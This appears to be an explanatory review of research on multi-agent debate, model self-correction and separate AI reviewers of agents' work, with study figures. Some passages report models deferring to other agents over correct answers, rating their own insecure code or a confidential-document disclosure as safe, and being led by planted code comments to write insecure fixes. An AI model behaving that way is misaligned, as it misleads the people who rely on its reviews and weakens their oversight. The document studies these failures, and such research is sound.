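Overall accuracy shows only the net effect of debate, which can correct wrong answers but also make right ones wrong. Suppose a group of agents answers 100 questions and initially gets 80 right. If debate then corrects 40% of the 20 wrong answers and makes 10% of the 80 right answers wrong, eight answers change in each direction. The group still has 80 right answers, although 16 of its answers have changed.

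With the same two rates, the result depends on how good the first answers were:

| Right at first | Corrected | Corrupted | Right after debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 16 | 6 | 70 |
| 80 | 8 | 8 | 80 |
| 90 | 4 | 9 | 85 |

A stronger group has fewer errors to correct and more right answers that debate could overturn, so it needs a much lower corruption rate to benefit from debate. The rates will differ between models, and the debate experiments described here did not include the strongest models of late 2026.

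Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Accuracy*, measured the two rates separately. Three agents running on Qwen3-4B, a small model, answered each question independently, and the researchers saved their responses. They then paired the agents and let one of each pair revise its answer after receiving nothing, the other agent's answer, or that answer with its full reasoning. Every condition started from the same saved responses, so the differences between conditions came from the messages.

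The table covers pairs in which exactly one agent was right at first. "Corrected" is the share of wrong agents that became right, and "preserved" is the share of right agents that stayed right.

| Message received | Medical exam: corrected | Medical exam: preserved | School maths: corrected | School maths: preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 98% | 13% | 92% |
| Answer only | 39% | 80% | 39% | 71% |
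| Answer and reasoning | 80% | 42% | 51% | 52% |

Full reasoning was very persuasive whether it was right or wrong. On the medical questions, it corrected twice as many wrong answers as a bare answer did, but it also persuaded more than half of the agents that had the right answer to switch to a wrong one. The average of the share of wrong answers corrected and the share of right answers kept is a rough measure of judgement, since an agent that always kept its answer or always copied the other agent's would score 50%. On medicine, agents scored 59% with a bare answer and 61% with full reasoning, a difference well within the margin of error. On school mathematics, they scored 52% with full reasoning, barely better than if they had always copied the other agent.

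These changes barely show in the overall scores. On the medical questions that at least one agent had got wrong, Li and colleagues compared 720 revisions made with full reasoning to the same revisions made without a message. Reasoning turned 86 wrong outcomes right and 75 right outcomes wrong, a net gain of 11. On school mathematics, estimated overall accuracy was 94.7% with or without the reasoning.

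When both agents started out wrong, full reasoning led to the right answer in only 0.3% to 1.4% of cases across four benchmarks, slightly less often than when an agent reconsidered alone. The agents chose between existing answers and very rarely combined two flawed attempts into a sound one.

Telling agents to check more carefully mainly made them less likely to change their answers. The researchers instructed agents to check the message's claims against the problem, then check their own reasoning, and only then decide. On the medical questions, this raised preservation from 42% to 67% but lowered correction from 80% to 57%, so the average of the two hardly changed.

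### Deference to other agents

Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, looked at why agents give up right answers. They formed groups of three from GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, in all ten possible combinations, and had each group debate for two rounds. The questions came from CommonSenseQA (everyday knowledge), MMLU (57 school and professional subjects) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems).

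The vote after debate was less accurate than the vote on first answers in 21 of 30 comparisons. Debate lowered accuracy for every group on CommonSenseQA but raised it for six of the ten groups on GSM8K. The largest drop was from 40% to 28%, in a group of one Llama and two Mistral agents on MMLU. The accuracy of groups with only GPT-4o-mini agents changed by less than one percentage point on each benchmark, well within sampling error.

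More individual answers changed from right to wrong than from wrong to right. An agent was most likely to abandon a right answer when no other agent shared it, and some agents that kept a right answer in the first round abandoned it in the second. The size of this effect varied. On GSM8K, for example, Llama abandoned right answers far more often than the other two models.

An outvoted agent may have good reason to change its mind, although Wynn and colleagues describe this pattern as social influence. Suppose there are two possible answers and three agents that are each right 75% of the time, independently of one another. An agent that disagrees with the other two is right only 25% of the time, so it should usually switch. Switching doesn't improve the group's answer, because the other two agents would have won the vote anyway. It also removes an objection that might have mattered in a later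 round. Agents that share a model also tend to share mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than this calculation implies.

The researchers also tested for sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell others what they seem to want to hear. They told the agents to maximise their score, with one point for each correct answer. The agents still abandoned right answers about as often as they did without this instruction, and in many cases more often. This suggests that a simple appeal to accuracy is not enough to stop them, but it doesn't rule out sycophancy, since a model that trusts the other agents too much may defer to them while trying to be accurate.

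*When Identity Skews Debate* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) provides clearer evidence of undue deference. In the study, agents running on the same model each read one other agent's response. When two Qwen2.5-32B agents disagreed on a medical question, an agent adopted the other's answer 80% of the time and kept its own 19% of the time. Neither had any reason to think the other was more capable, so if they had judged the answers on their merits, the two figures should have been about equal.

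### Mentioning an error without adopting it

An agent that reads a false claim may repeat it to dispute it, and a careless measurement can count this as a new error. In a June 2026 preprint, Rodrigues reported that agents made more false statements when they saw all of their teammates' messages. The rate of such statements, labelled hallucinations, rose from 0.492 to 0.658. Rodrigues interpreted the increase as one agent's error spreading to the others.

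Rodrigues has since withdrawn that interpretation. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (Rodrigues, 2026) describes a re-scoring in October of outputs from a later version of the experiment. Three agents planned a trip, and the booking agent's instructions named the wrong destination. A language model judge had flagged any statement that conflicted with the correct facts, so a planner that wrote that the booking agent had the wrong city could receive the same mark as one that planned a trip to that city.

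For the re-scoring, three models from different companies labelled whether each output asserted a wrong fact or attributed it to another source. Sharing messages raised the error rate by 0.20 when every mention of a wrong fact counted as an error, but changed it by −0.02, statistically indistinguishable from zero, when only assertions counted. Of 50 outputs that the other two agents wrote after seeing the booking agent's messages, 49 attributed the wrong destination to another source and none adopted it.

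The saved data from the June runs do not include the outputs, so nobody can re-score them. People have not yet checked the new labels, and the instructions invited the agents to point out discrepancies. Further runs in November gave mixed results. With Claude Haiku 4.5 agents, sharing messages lowered the rate of asserted errors by 0.05 if two judges had to agree and raised it by 0.02 if either judge was enough. With the stronger Claude Opus 5.5, sharing messages lowered the rate from 0.16 to 0.02, according to one judge, but the agents mentioned wrong facts more often.

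The mistake can affect debate studies that score the messages agents send before the final answer, and it would make the agents that openly report conflicts look worst. Studies that only compare final answers with an answer key are unaffected.

### Protecting dissent

The standard debate procedure already offers some protection, because agents commit to an answer before they see anyone else's. This only helps if the harness keeps the first answers and counts them, or at least compares them with the final ones. The evidence for doing so is indirect but fairly strong. In most of the tests by Choi and colleagues and by Wynn and colleagues, the vote on first answers did at least as well as debate.

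In *Debate or Vote*, Choi and colleagues also tested two rules meant to stop agents from abandoning right answers. Under the first, an agent kept its answer if it matched the previous round's majority. Under the second, an agent adopted the majority answer 30% of the time. After five rounds, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy was 75.2% with the first rule and 75.8% with the second, compared with 70.8% with neither and 76.9% from voting without debate. The rules protect a right answer only when the majority holds it.

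To find a theoretical upper limit, the researchers had agents keep any correct answer, which raised accuracy to 82.9%. No real system could do this without already knowing the answers. Part of the gain comes from extra attempts, since an agent that changes its guess repeatedly will sometimes reach the right answer and then keep it.

Another approach is to hide which agent gave each response. Debate prompts normally tell an agent which response is its own, but Choi and colleagues removed these labels and showed the responses in random order. This reduced how often Qwen2.5-32B agents adopted the other agent's answer from 80% to 51%, and they kept their own answer 49% of the time. The labels had pushed agents towards the other agent's answer in 18 of the 20 combinations of five models and four benchmarks.

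Hiding the labels usually reduced corruption (a wrong agent misleading a right one) more than correction (a right agent correcting a wrong one). For Qwen2.5-32B on the medical questions, the corruption rate fell by 64% and the correction rate by 15%. But the accuracy of the final vote stayed about the same, probably in part because copies of the same model agree on most questions, so few votes depend on how they settle their disagreements.

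Anonymity would be a drawback if some agents were better informed than others. In a test with assigned roles, hiding the labels reduced deference to both a "doctor" and a general "assistant" by a third. But the two were about equally accurate on the medical questions, and agents deferred to the assistant more often than to the doctor even when the labels were visible. The test therefore can't show what happens when a real expert is made anonymous.

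A harness can also keep minority answers and the reasons for them instead of reporting only the winner. Li and colleagues cite two systems from 2026 along these lines: Free-MAD, which does not aim for consensus and scores the whole debate, and Minority Sentinel, which learns when to overturn a majority. If one agent out of five in the customer-database case had known that the billing system relied on the older records, it would have lost the vote, but its written objection would have shown the developer what to check.

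*When Debate Helps* (2026) offers some evidence that minority answers are worth keeping. In one of its tests, debate beat a majority vote, but the agents' first answers included the right one more often than the group's final answer was right. A minority report would preserve the answers the group didn't choose, but someone would still have to recognise which were right.

### Where debate helps

Debate can help most when at least one agent finds the right answer but the majority misses it. In *When Debate Helps*, the gains from debate were larger where more of the first proposals were right. Agents running on Qwen3-4B consistently gained more from debate than from voting, while those on the older Qwen2.5-3B gained hardly anything.

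Mixing models is one way to get more varied first answers. Zhang and colleagues drew each debate response at random from either GPT-4o-mini or Llama 3.1 70B. With the original debate method, the mixed groups averaged 76.7% accuracy across nine benchmarks, compared with 74.3% for groups using only GPT-4o-mini and 69.9% for groups using only Llama. The mixed groups did well on questions that only one of the two models could solve. But GPT-4o-mini using chain of thought without debate averaged 77.0% on the same benchmarks, slightly higher than the mixed groups.

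The harm from including a weak model in a debate can outweigh the benefit of mixing models. In experiments by Wynn and colleagues, debate raised the MMLU score of a group with one agent of each model from 58% to 63%, the largest gain in the study, but GPT-4o-mini alone scored 83%. If the strongest model is known, asking it directly would be better than holding a debate, unless the other models have information or abilities it lacks.

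The clearest success among the methods that Zhang and colleagues tested was in programming. With GPT-4o-mini, a method called AgentVerse solved 85.6% of the problems in HumanEval, a set of short coding tasks, compared with 78.1% for chain of thought. Unlike the other debate methods, AgentVerse runs the programs and shows the agents the results. This new evidence about whether the code worked probably helped the agents more than one another's arguments did.

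## Can a model find the errors in its own work?

A model can also check its own answer without a debate, either later in the same session or in a fresh one. In 2023, such checks usually made answers to reasoning questions worse. These checks help newer models on some tasks, especially when the answer is easy to test, but the models still approve many of their own mistakes. Whether a fresh session helps depends on why the model missed the error.

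### Three reasons for missing an error

Suppose an agent writes a function that counts working days and mistakenly includes Saturdays. It then reviews the function and approves it. Discussions of such failures often merge three explanations:

- Missing knowledge: the model doesn't know something it needs, such as how the programming language numbers the days of the week.
- Anchoring: the model could recognise the error, but earlier text in its context, such as its reasoning about the function, draws it back to the same conclusion.
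- Favouring its own work: the model judges a text more leniently when the text is, or appears to be, its own.

They predict different results if the same model reviews the function in a fresh session:

| Explanation | Expected effect of a fresh session |
|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | None, unless the new session also supplies the missing information |
| Anchoring | Better reviews, unless the work itself is enough to mislead the reviewer |
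| Favouring its own work | Better reviews if the bias comes from the layout of the conversation, but not if the model favours text that resembles its own |

More than one cause can be at work in the same review.

### Self-correction since 2023

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models answer a question, review the answer and answer again without outside feedback. After two rounds, accuracy had fallen for every model on every benchmark. GPT-4 dropped from 95.5% to 89.0% on school mathematics, and GPT-3.5 dropped from 75.8% to 41.8% on common-sense questions. The wrong options in the common-sense test often looked relevant, so asking the model to look for problems could push it towards one of them.

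Earlier studies had reported gains because they used the answer key to stop the process as soon as an answer was right. The model could therefore correct wrong answers but had no chance to change right ones. Under this rule, GPT-3.5 reached 89.7% on the same common-sense questions.

Newer models do better, at least on some tasks. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them on several benchmarks. One consisted of logic puzzles in which the model must find true-or-false values that satisfy a formula. Such values are hard to find but easy to check by substituting them into the formula. Another used multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. The table shows the share of all answers that changed.

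| Model | Puzzles: wrong to right | Puzzles: right to wrong | Expert questions: wrong to right | Expert questions: right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 32.5% | 2.1% | 9.0% | 6.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 22.6% | 0.4% | 15.5% | 8.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17.9% | 0.0% | 11.0% | 8.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 14.5% | 0.4% | 15.0% | 8.5% |
| Gemini Pro | 3.0% | 0.0% | 10.6% | 9.3% |

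The Gemini Pro row uses Gemini 3 Pro for the puzzles and Gemini 2.5 Pro for the expert questions. On the puzzles, the models almost never changed a right answer to a wrong one. On the expert questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro made about as many new mistakes as corrections. Across the subtasks of a third benchmark, gains were also larger where answers were easier to check. Gains were measured against a single first answer, not against a vote among several.

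A strong first answer leaves fewer errors for a review to find. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) reports that Claude and Codex had opposite outcomes when each reviewed its own draft programs. It suggests that the two models check their work to different extents before they submit a draft.

Reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering, often check their answers without being told to, but most of these checks change nothing. *First Try Matters* (2025) examined eight such models and found that over 90% of the reflections after a candidate answer confirmed it, and usually fewer than 2% corrected a wrong answer. Many of the confirmed answers were right, so the low correction rate alone does not show that the checks were poor. But *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1's checks after answering repaired only five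 failed answers, all by fixing the format.

### When the model lacks the knowledge

A model may recognise that an answer is wrong even if it cannot produce the right one. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) showed Gemma 3 27B its own answers to about 7,200 trivia questions and asked whether each was correct. It approved 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones.

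The model's approval is therefore only weak evidence that an answer is right. Its first answers were right 75.5% of the time, and these rates imply that about 82% of the answers it approved were right. Its rejection is stronger evidence that an answer is wrong, since about 84% of the rejected answers were wrong. When the model answered again, its accuracy rose to 79.2%. It changed nearly all the wrong answers it had rejected, but most of the replacements were also wrong.

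A model can accept its own errors even when it checks them in a fresh session. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six small open models that can read images, using medical images. Each model judged wrong answers from all six in a fresh session, without being told which model had written them. All six were more likely to accept their own wrong answers than the others'. After adjusting for how lenient each model was and how convincing each author's errors were, the odds of acceptance were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high for a model's own errors. At these ratios, a model that accepted half of the other models' wrong answers would accept between 70% and 90% of its own.

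The models may have misread the image in the same way twice rather than shown favouritism. When they answered the question again without seeing the earlier answer, they gave the same wrong answer or a compatible one in 79% of cases. Anchoring on the earlier answer therefore cannot explain most of these repeated errors.

Asking a narrower question worked better. When the second answer differed from the first, the model turned the disagreement into a specific question about the image. A fresh session answered that question without seeing either proposed answer, and a fixed rule then determined whether to keep or withdraw the original approval. This method withdrew approval from 23.9% of the wrong answers that the model had approved, but also from 12.1% of the right ones.

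Even very capable models cannot check work against information they do not have. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), ten models, including GPT-6 Astra and four Claude models, reviewed their own and one another's programs. Half of the programs rested on mistaken assumptions, and each of these was matched with a correct program that the same model had written for the same request. Reviewers accepted the correct program and rejected the wrong one in only 4% to 19% of pairs. The more lenient models, including all four Claude models, accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong programs. The stricter ones, including GPT-6 Astra, rejected 41% to 58% of the correct programs. These results apply only to reviewers given the same limited information as in that test.

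Models' limited ability to find their own errors comes partly from their training. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that even small models judged their own solutions much more accurately after being trained to do so. Training them only to produce solutions helped far less.

### How earlier text anchors a model

A wrong solution can mislead a model even if another model wrote it. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models problems, each paired with a wrong solution, and told them to verify that solution before writing their own. The wrong solutions came from a few open models, so most of the models tested were given another model's work.

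On difficult problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, gpt-oss-20b scored 52% without the wrong solution and 18% with it. The strongest models tested were much less affected. GPT-5 fell from 89% to 88% on the same problems and from 91% to 85% on another competition. Gemini 3 Pro's score did not change on either set. The sets had only 10 and 21 problems, with 16 attempts at each problem, so small differences mean little.

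Telling the models that the solution was wrong usually did not remove the effect. On an arithmetic puzzle, Cheng and colleagues found that the models' new solutions were closer in structure to the wrong one than solutions they wrote without seeing it. The accuracy of gpt-oss-20b declined when it repeatedly revised its own answer, whereas a majority vote over separate attempts became more accurate as the number of attempts grew.

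These models were solving problems, not just judging solutions, but a reviewer faces a similar difficulty. A fresh session can leave out the author's reasoning but must include the work under review. A reviewer could solve the problem before reading the work, although the medical-image results show that it may then repeat the mistake.

The position of old reasoning also matters. *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (2026) tested Qwen3-14B on questions where reasoning already in the context conflicted with the current evidence. When the model continued from the old reasoning, it followed that reasoning in 72.2% of cases. Instructing it to check the reasoning against the evidence did not help, and it still followed the old reasoning in 73.6% of cases. But when the model started reasoning afresh and was shown the old reasoning as notes that might be outdated, it followed the evidence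 in 86.6% of cases. A reviewer may therefore be able to see old reasoning and still escape its influence.

A long context may also make a model check itself less. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) took nearly finished pieces of reasoning, cut off the last 64 tokens (words or word fragments), and had the model write the ending again. With extra text or earlier conversation in the context, the model was more likely to stop reasoning and less likely to use words associated with checking. The reasoning up to the cut was identical, so the context must have caused the difference.

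*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) describes an AI system that assessed many comments from scientific reviewers in one conversation. It decided that one reviewer was commenting on the wrong paper, then applied nearly the same reasoning to that reviewer's remaining comments. Experts rated all of those comments correct. Assessing each comment in a separate session would have kept the first mistake from affecting the rest.

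### The self-correction blind spot

To test whether a model treats an error differently when it appears in its own reply, a researcher has to keep the error the same. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, did this with questions to which a wrong answer or a faulty solution was attached. In one version, the faulty text was in the user's message. In the other, it was at the start of the model's reply, and the model continued from there. Tsui defines the blind spot as

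1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message).

For example, Claude Sonnet 4 correctly answered 97.4% of school mathematics problems when the faulty solution was in the user's message and 65.5% when the solution was in the model's own reply. Its blind spot was therefore 1 − 0.655/0.974, or about 33%. For the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 65.2% and 1.9%, a blind spot of 97%.

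The average over 14 open models that do not reason before answering was 64.5%. This means that of every 100 errors a typical model could overcome in a user's message, it overcame only about 35 when the same errors were in its own reply. Missing knowledge cannot explain this gap, since the model needs the same knowledge in both cases. Anchoring on the wrong answer cannot easily explain it either, because the wrong answer is in the context both times.

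However, the two versions differ in the text's place in the conversation as well as its apparent author. A model is expected to respond to a user's message, but it can stop after stating its own answer. Tsui notes that the design cannot separate these two factors. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) supports the view that the structure of the conversation matters. An instruction to correct an error could redirect a model when it came as a new user message, but did not work reliably when the researchers inserted it into the model's own text.

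Much of the blind spot seems to come from training. Tsui counted words that often introduce a correction, such as "wait" and "however", in collections of training examples. The typical example had none in four collections used for ordinary models, and between 30 and 170 in two collections written by reasoning models. Training Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples written by reasoning models reduced its blind spot by 76%. Adding "Wait" after the error, without any training, reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) argues that the role carrying the text matters more than the word "Wait" itself.

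Reasoning models had a small or negative blind spot, meaning that some did better when the error was in their own reply. The 64.5% figure therefore describes an older type of model and does not apply to the reasoning models that most agents now run on.

It also does not show how many real mistakes a fresh session would catch, because the researchers inserted the errors themselves. Tsui also collected mistakes that three small models had made and failed to correct. When these mistakes appeared in a user's message, the models reached the right answer in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases, depending on the model and the source of the mistakes. Moving the mistakes to a user's message was therefore not enough for the models to correct the great majority of them, likely because the models lacked the necessary knowledge.

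### Self-attribution bias

Tsui's models did not have to judge their work. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, asked models for an explicit rating and varied how the conversation presented the work. They tested ten models that were at or near the frontier in 2025, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in three layouts:

- New context: the work appeared in a user's message, and the model rated it.
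- Previous turn: the work appeared as the model's earlier reply, and the user then asked for a rating.
- Same turn: the model produced the work and rated it in a single reply.

In one task, the models fixed bugs in real software and rated the fixes for correctness. In another, comments planted in the code led them to write insecure fixes, and they then rated the risk or decided whether to approve the change. Other tasks involved computer actions, such as responding to a fraudulent email or forwarding a confidential document. The researchers also used essays and multiple-choice questions.

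Models tended to rate the same work as safer or more correct when it appeared to be their own. In one setting, they were five times as likely to approve an insecure fix when it seemed to be theirs. In a simulation with confidential emails, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of disclosing a document as 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new context, but as 0 when the disclosure appeared as its own action. Large shifts in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer.

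The bias also made ratings less useful for telling good work from bad. One measure of this is the probability that a correct fix is rated higher than a faulty one, where 0.5 is chance. When GPT-5 rated its own fixes, the value was 0.99 in a new context, 0.92 in the previous-turn layout and 0.89 in the same-turn layout. Its ratings of faulty fixes had risen more than its ratings of correct ones. In a test on insecure code, letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason for longer did not consistently reduce the bias.

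Tests that use work the model did not write can miss this bias. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's fixes, the value stayed at 0.99 even in the two layouts that presented the fixes as Claude's own. The bias was strongest when a model had written the work itself, so something about the text must have mattered as well as its position. On a fixed set of essays that the models had not written, seven of the ten models were harsher on average when the essays were presented as their own.

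A developer who tests a self-review prompt on a standard collection of code could therefore find no bias, even though the bias is strong when the model reviews its own code. An approval threshold chosen in that test would let through more of the model's faulty work than expected. A proper test needs work that the model has just produced.

In a new context, telling the model that it or another model had written an insecure fix made little difference, typically changing the average rating by less than half a point out of ten. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that such labels can bias judges in both directions, so their effect may depend on the task. For code review, the results of Khullar and colleagues suggest that moving the work into a new context matters more than hiding the author's name. However, they tested short exchanges, not agents that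 had worked for hours and compacted their history.

### Self-preference

Self-preference is a model's tendency to choose its own answer over another model's. Many studies have reported it, but a model that gets a question wrong is also likely to judge answers to that question poorly. It may choose its own wrong answer because it can't tell which answer is right.

In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) separated favouritism from other reasons a judge might choose its own worse answer. They took cases where the judge's answer was worse than a competing one, then replaced it with an equally unsuccessful answer from a different model. If the judge chose the replacement just as often, choosing its own answer was not evidence of favouritism.

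On reading questions, Llama 4 Scout gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 35.3% of being better, only 6.5 percentage points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. Across the experiments they repeated, Roytburg and colleagues attribute 89.6% of measured self-preference to the judge's uncertainty. Some real preference remained, and it was larger for a few models, such as Gemma 2 9B, which still favoured its own weaker answers by 22.9 points in a test of general helpfulness.

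Khullar and colleagues had models judge the same work in different layouts, so the question was equally difficult each time. The control therefore does not explain away self-attribution bias, but it does mean that a model's approval of its own mistakes is weak evidence that it favours itself.

### Cross-Context Review

*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested fresh sessions directly. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote ten programs, ten technical documents and ten presentation scripts in Korean. Five errors were then planted in each of the 30 pieces, for a total of 150. One error made a function count Saturdays as working days, and another made a presentation script credit the wrong company with a technical standard.

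The same model reviewed every piece under four conditions. Song counted a reported problem as correct if its location and description matched a planted error closely enough. Three measures summarise the results:

- Precision is the share of reported problems that match a planted error.
- Recall is the share of planted errors that the reviewer found.
- F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is high only if both are high.

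In a fresh session, the reviewer reported an average of 4.5 problems per piece, of which 1.4 matched one of the five planted errors. That gives a precision of about 31% and a recall of about 28%. The figures in the table differ slightly because Song calculated precision and recall for each piece and then averaged them.

| Review | What the reviewer saw | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
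| Fresh session | The work only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| One review in the same session | The full history | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Fresh session with the original prompt | The work and the prompt | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Second review in the same session | The full history and the first review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

The first version of the paper reported that the fresh session beat all three alternatives. Its statistical tests used only the first of three runs, in which the fresh session scored 37.2%. In the other two runs, the fresh session scored 25.0% and 23.7% and did not come first in either.

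Song later excluded the third run of single same-session reviews. In that run, 92% of the descriptions of reported problems appeared word for word in the script that had written the result files, so Song could not confirm that they came from the model. The run's F1 had been unusually low, at 19.4%. Without it, only the advantage over a second review in the same session was statistically significant (p = 0.004). The advantage over a single same-session review could easily be due to chance (p = 0.26), and the advantage over the reviewer that saw the original prompt fell just short of significance (p = 0.057).

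A difference in language complicates even the surviving result. The same-session reviewers wrote in Korean, and the fresh-session reviewers wrote in English. A model may reason better in English, but the program that matched reported problems to planted errors used Korean descriptions, so it may have missed some matches in the English reviews. The experiment supports the limited advice that, if a model has already reviewed its work once, another review is probably better done in a fresh session than in the same conversation.

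Every condition missed between 72% and 78% of the planted errors, though strict matching may account for some of the misses. The model had originally written the text without these errors, so it may have known enough to recognise many of them. Its own natural mistakes could therefore be harder to find.

The reviewer that saw the original prompt scored lower, but that is not a good reason to withhold requirements from reviewers. The difference could be due to chance, and a reviewer can spot many of the planted errors, such as contradictions and wrong facts, without knowing what the user asked for. A reviewer would need to know what the user asked for to spot the bug in the customer-database case.

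## What should a reviewing agent see and be allowed to do?

A developer who starts a reviewer in a fresh session still has to decide what it reads, which model it runs on, whether it can run or change the work, when it starts and what happens to its findings. Each choice affects how independent the review is, and making it more independent usually means giving something up.

| Choice | What protects independence | What it can cost |
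|---|---|---|
| Material | The task and the work, without the author's reasoning or claims | The reviewer may not know which assumptions to question |
| Model | A different model from the author's | The other model may be weaker |
| Tools | Running the work on inputs the reviewer chooses | Time, and a risk of damaging the work |
| Editing | Reporting problems without fixing them | The author has to understand the problem and repair it |
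| Timing | Reviewing finished work before anyone accepts it | There may be little time left for repairs |
| Findings | Sending them to the author in full, with evidence | A false alarm can spoil correct work |

A reviewing agent should not edit the work it reviews, because if it fixes a bug, it becomes the author of the fix, which then has no independent reviewer.

### Seventeen designs compared

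Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, compared 17 ways of having an agent's work checked. They used tasks from two benchmarks. Terminal-Bench consists of jobs done through a command line, such as setting up a web server, and SWE-bench Verified consists of real issues from open-source Python projects. Seven models did the work: Qwen3.7-Max, Qwen3.8-Max, GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro, DeepSeek V4-Flash, Kimi-K2.7-Code and MiniMax-M2.5. The designs fall into four layers:

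- Initial instructions told the agent at the start to run its finished work, read the output and fix any faults.
- Reminders told it to do the same during the work, either after each edit or every few turns.
- Completion gates stopped the agent when it tried to finish and sent it back to check its own work.
- Separate review had another model examine the work in a fresh session and return its findings to the agent for repair.

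Without any of these checks, the models solved an average of 55.1% of the Terminal-Bench tasks and 70.9% of the SWE-bench tasks. The table shows the average change from these rates in percentage points, and the cost, including the review and any repairs, as a multiple of the cost without a check.

| Layer | Designs | Terminal-Bench | Cost | SWE-bench Verified | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial instructions | 2 | +1.2 to +3.3 | 1.03–1.08 | −1.1 to +3.9 | 0.93–0.94 |
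| Reminders | 3 | +3.5 to +5.4 | 0.90–1.12 | −0.3 to +3.6 | 0.85–0.89 |
| Completion gates | 8 | +0.7 to +6.0 | up to 1.76 | −0.5 to +6.2 | up to 1.56 |
| Separate review | 4 | +5.9 to +9.5 | 1.13–1.25 | +3.9 to +6.6 | 1.00–1.04 |

Unprompted agents rarely tested their work as they went. On Terminal-Bench, only 6% to 14% of their editing turns were followed by a recognisable check before they edited again or stopped. Reminders brought modest gains and also reduced how much text the agents produced, by 14% to 25% on Terminal-Bench.

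Three of the eight completion gates sent the agent a message saying that an automated check had found its work incomplete, although no check had run. When this arrived as a user message, agents typically worked for another 12 to 19 steps, compared with four to six after a request to look over their changes. The best gate used this false rejection and also intervened once 80% of the time had passed. It raised scores by 6.0 points on Terminal-Bench and 6.2 on SWE-bench Verified, but the false rejections raised costs by about half or more. An early request to recheck the work, without the false claim, raised scores by 4.8 and 4.1 points at 1.13 and 1.20 times the cost.

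Separate review cost less than false rejection partly because a run ended when the reviewer approved the work, whereas a false rejection reopens every run it reaches, including those that were already correct. The reviewer model's output also cost less than a quarter as much as that of the two Qwen author models.

On SWE-bench Verified, much of the gain from separate review came from one author model, Kimi-K2.7-Code, which improved by 13.8 to 20.7 points depending on the review design. The other six models improved by an average of 1.9 to 4.8 points, less than the 6.7 points they gained from the best completion gate. For those six, the advantage of separate review on this benchmark was its low cost.

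### A bug the author's tests missed

One Terminal-Bench task was to rewrite a COBOL program in Python so that the new version produced identical files. The program processes transactions and updates account, book and transaction files. Qwen3.7-Max wrote the Python version, tested it on valid and invalid transactions, and reported that it had finished.

The reviewer then gave both programs a transaction that pushed an account balance below zero. The Python program wrote a 103-byte accounts file, and the COBOL program wrote a 102-byte one. COBOL stored the balance in a field with no room for a sign, so it left out the minus sign that Python wrote. Python's extra character broke the record's fixed layout.

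The reviewer reported this to the author, which reproduced the difference, changed how the program formatted numbers, and compared the two programs again. The new version passed the benchmark's hidden tests. In a run without review, the same model also compared the two programs and declared success, but its version failed those tests.

The author and the reviewer used the same method, but the reviewer tried an input that the author hadn't considered. The COBOL program's output for that input was new evidence that even an ideal decision maker could have used. It also let the author easily confirm the finding instead of taking the reviewer's word for it.

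In another case, a reviewer may not have been necessary. MiniMax-M2.5 had to write a search pattern for dates in log lines that also contain an internet address. Its pattern missed dates that came before the address. A reviewer found the bug by testing such a line, and the author fixed it. In a different run, however, the same model found the same bug in its own work after a completion gate falsely rejected the work, so a reason to keep testing was enough.

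### What produced the gain?

The reviewer was always Qwen3.7-Plus, a different model from the author, working in a fresh session. It had access to the author's workspace and could run commands, so it could gather new evidence. It had detailed instructions to list the requirements, test each one and approve nothing it had not seen working. The experiment shows that this combination helped, but we can't attribute the gain to any one part.

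Each part could plausibly matter. A fresh session avoids the self-attribution bias that Khullar and colleagues measured, and a different model may be less likely than the author's own model to accept the author's errors, as in *Verification Mirage*. The COBOL case shows the value of running the work. Researchers could separate these effects by having each author's own model and a different model review the same work in fresh sessions, with and without tools, and comparing the results.

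The reviewer did not need to be a stronger model than the author. Reviews by Qwen3.7-Plus raised the Terminal-Bench score of Qwen3.7-Max, a more expensive model, by 10.7 to 19.0 points. On SWE-bench Verified, the same pairing changed the score by only −1.1 to +4.6 points, so a reviewer's value depends heavily on the task.

Zhang and colleagues chose only 31 Terminal-Bench tasks and about 30 from SWE-bench Verified, and planned three attempts at each for every model and design. A single attempt therefore changes a model's score by more than one point, and a five-point difference amounts to about four attempts. The averages over seven models are steadier, but they come from the same few tasks. They are good evidence that separate review helped in this setting, but they only weakly indicate which of the four review designs is best.

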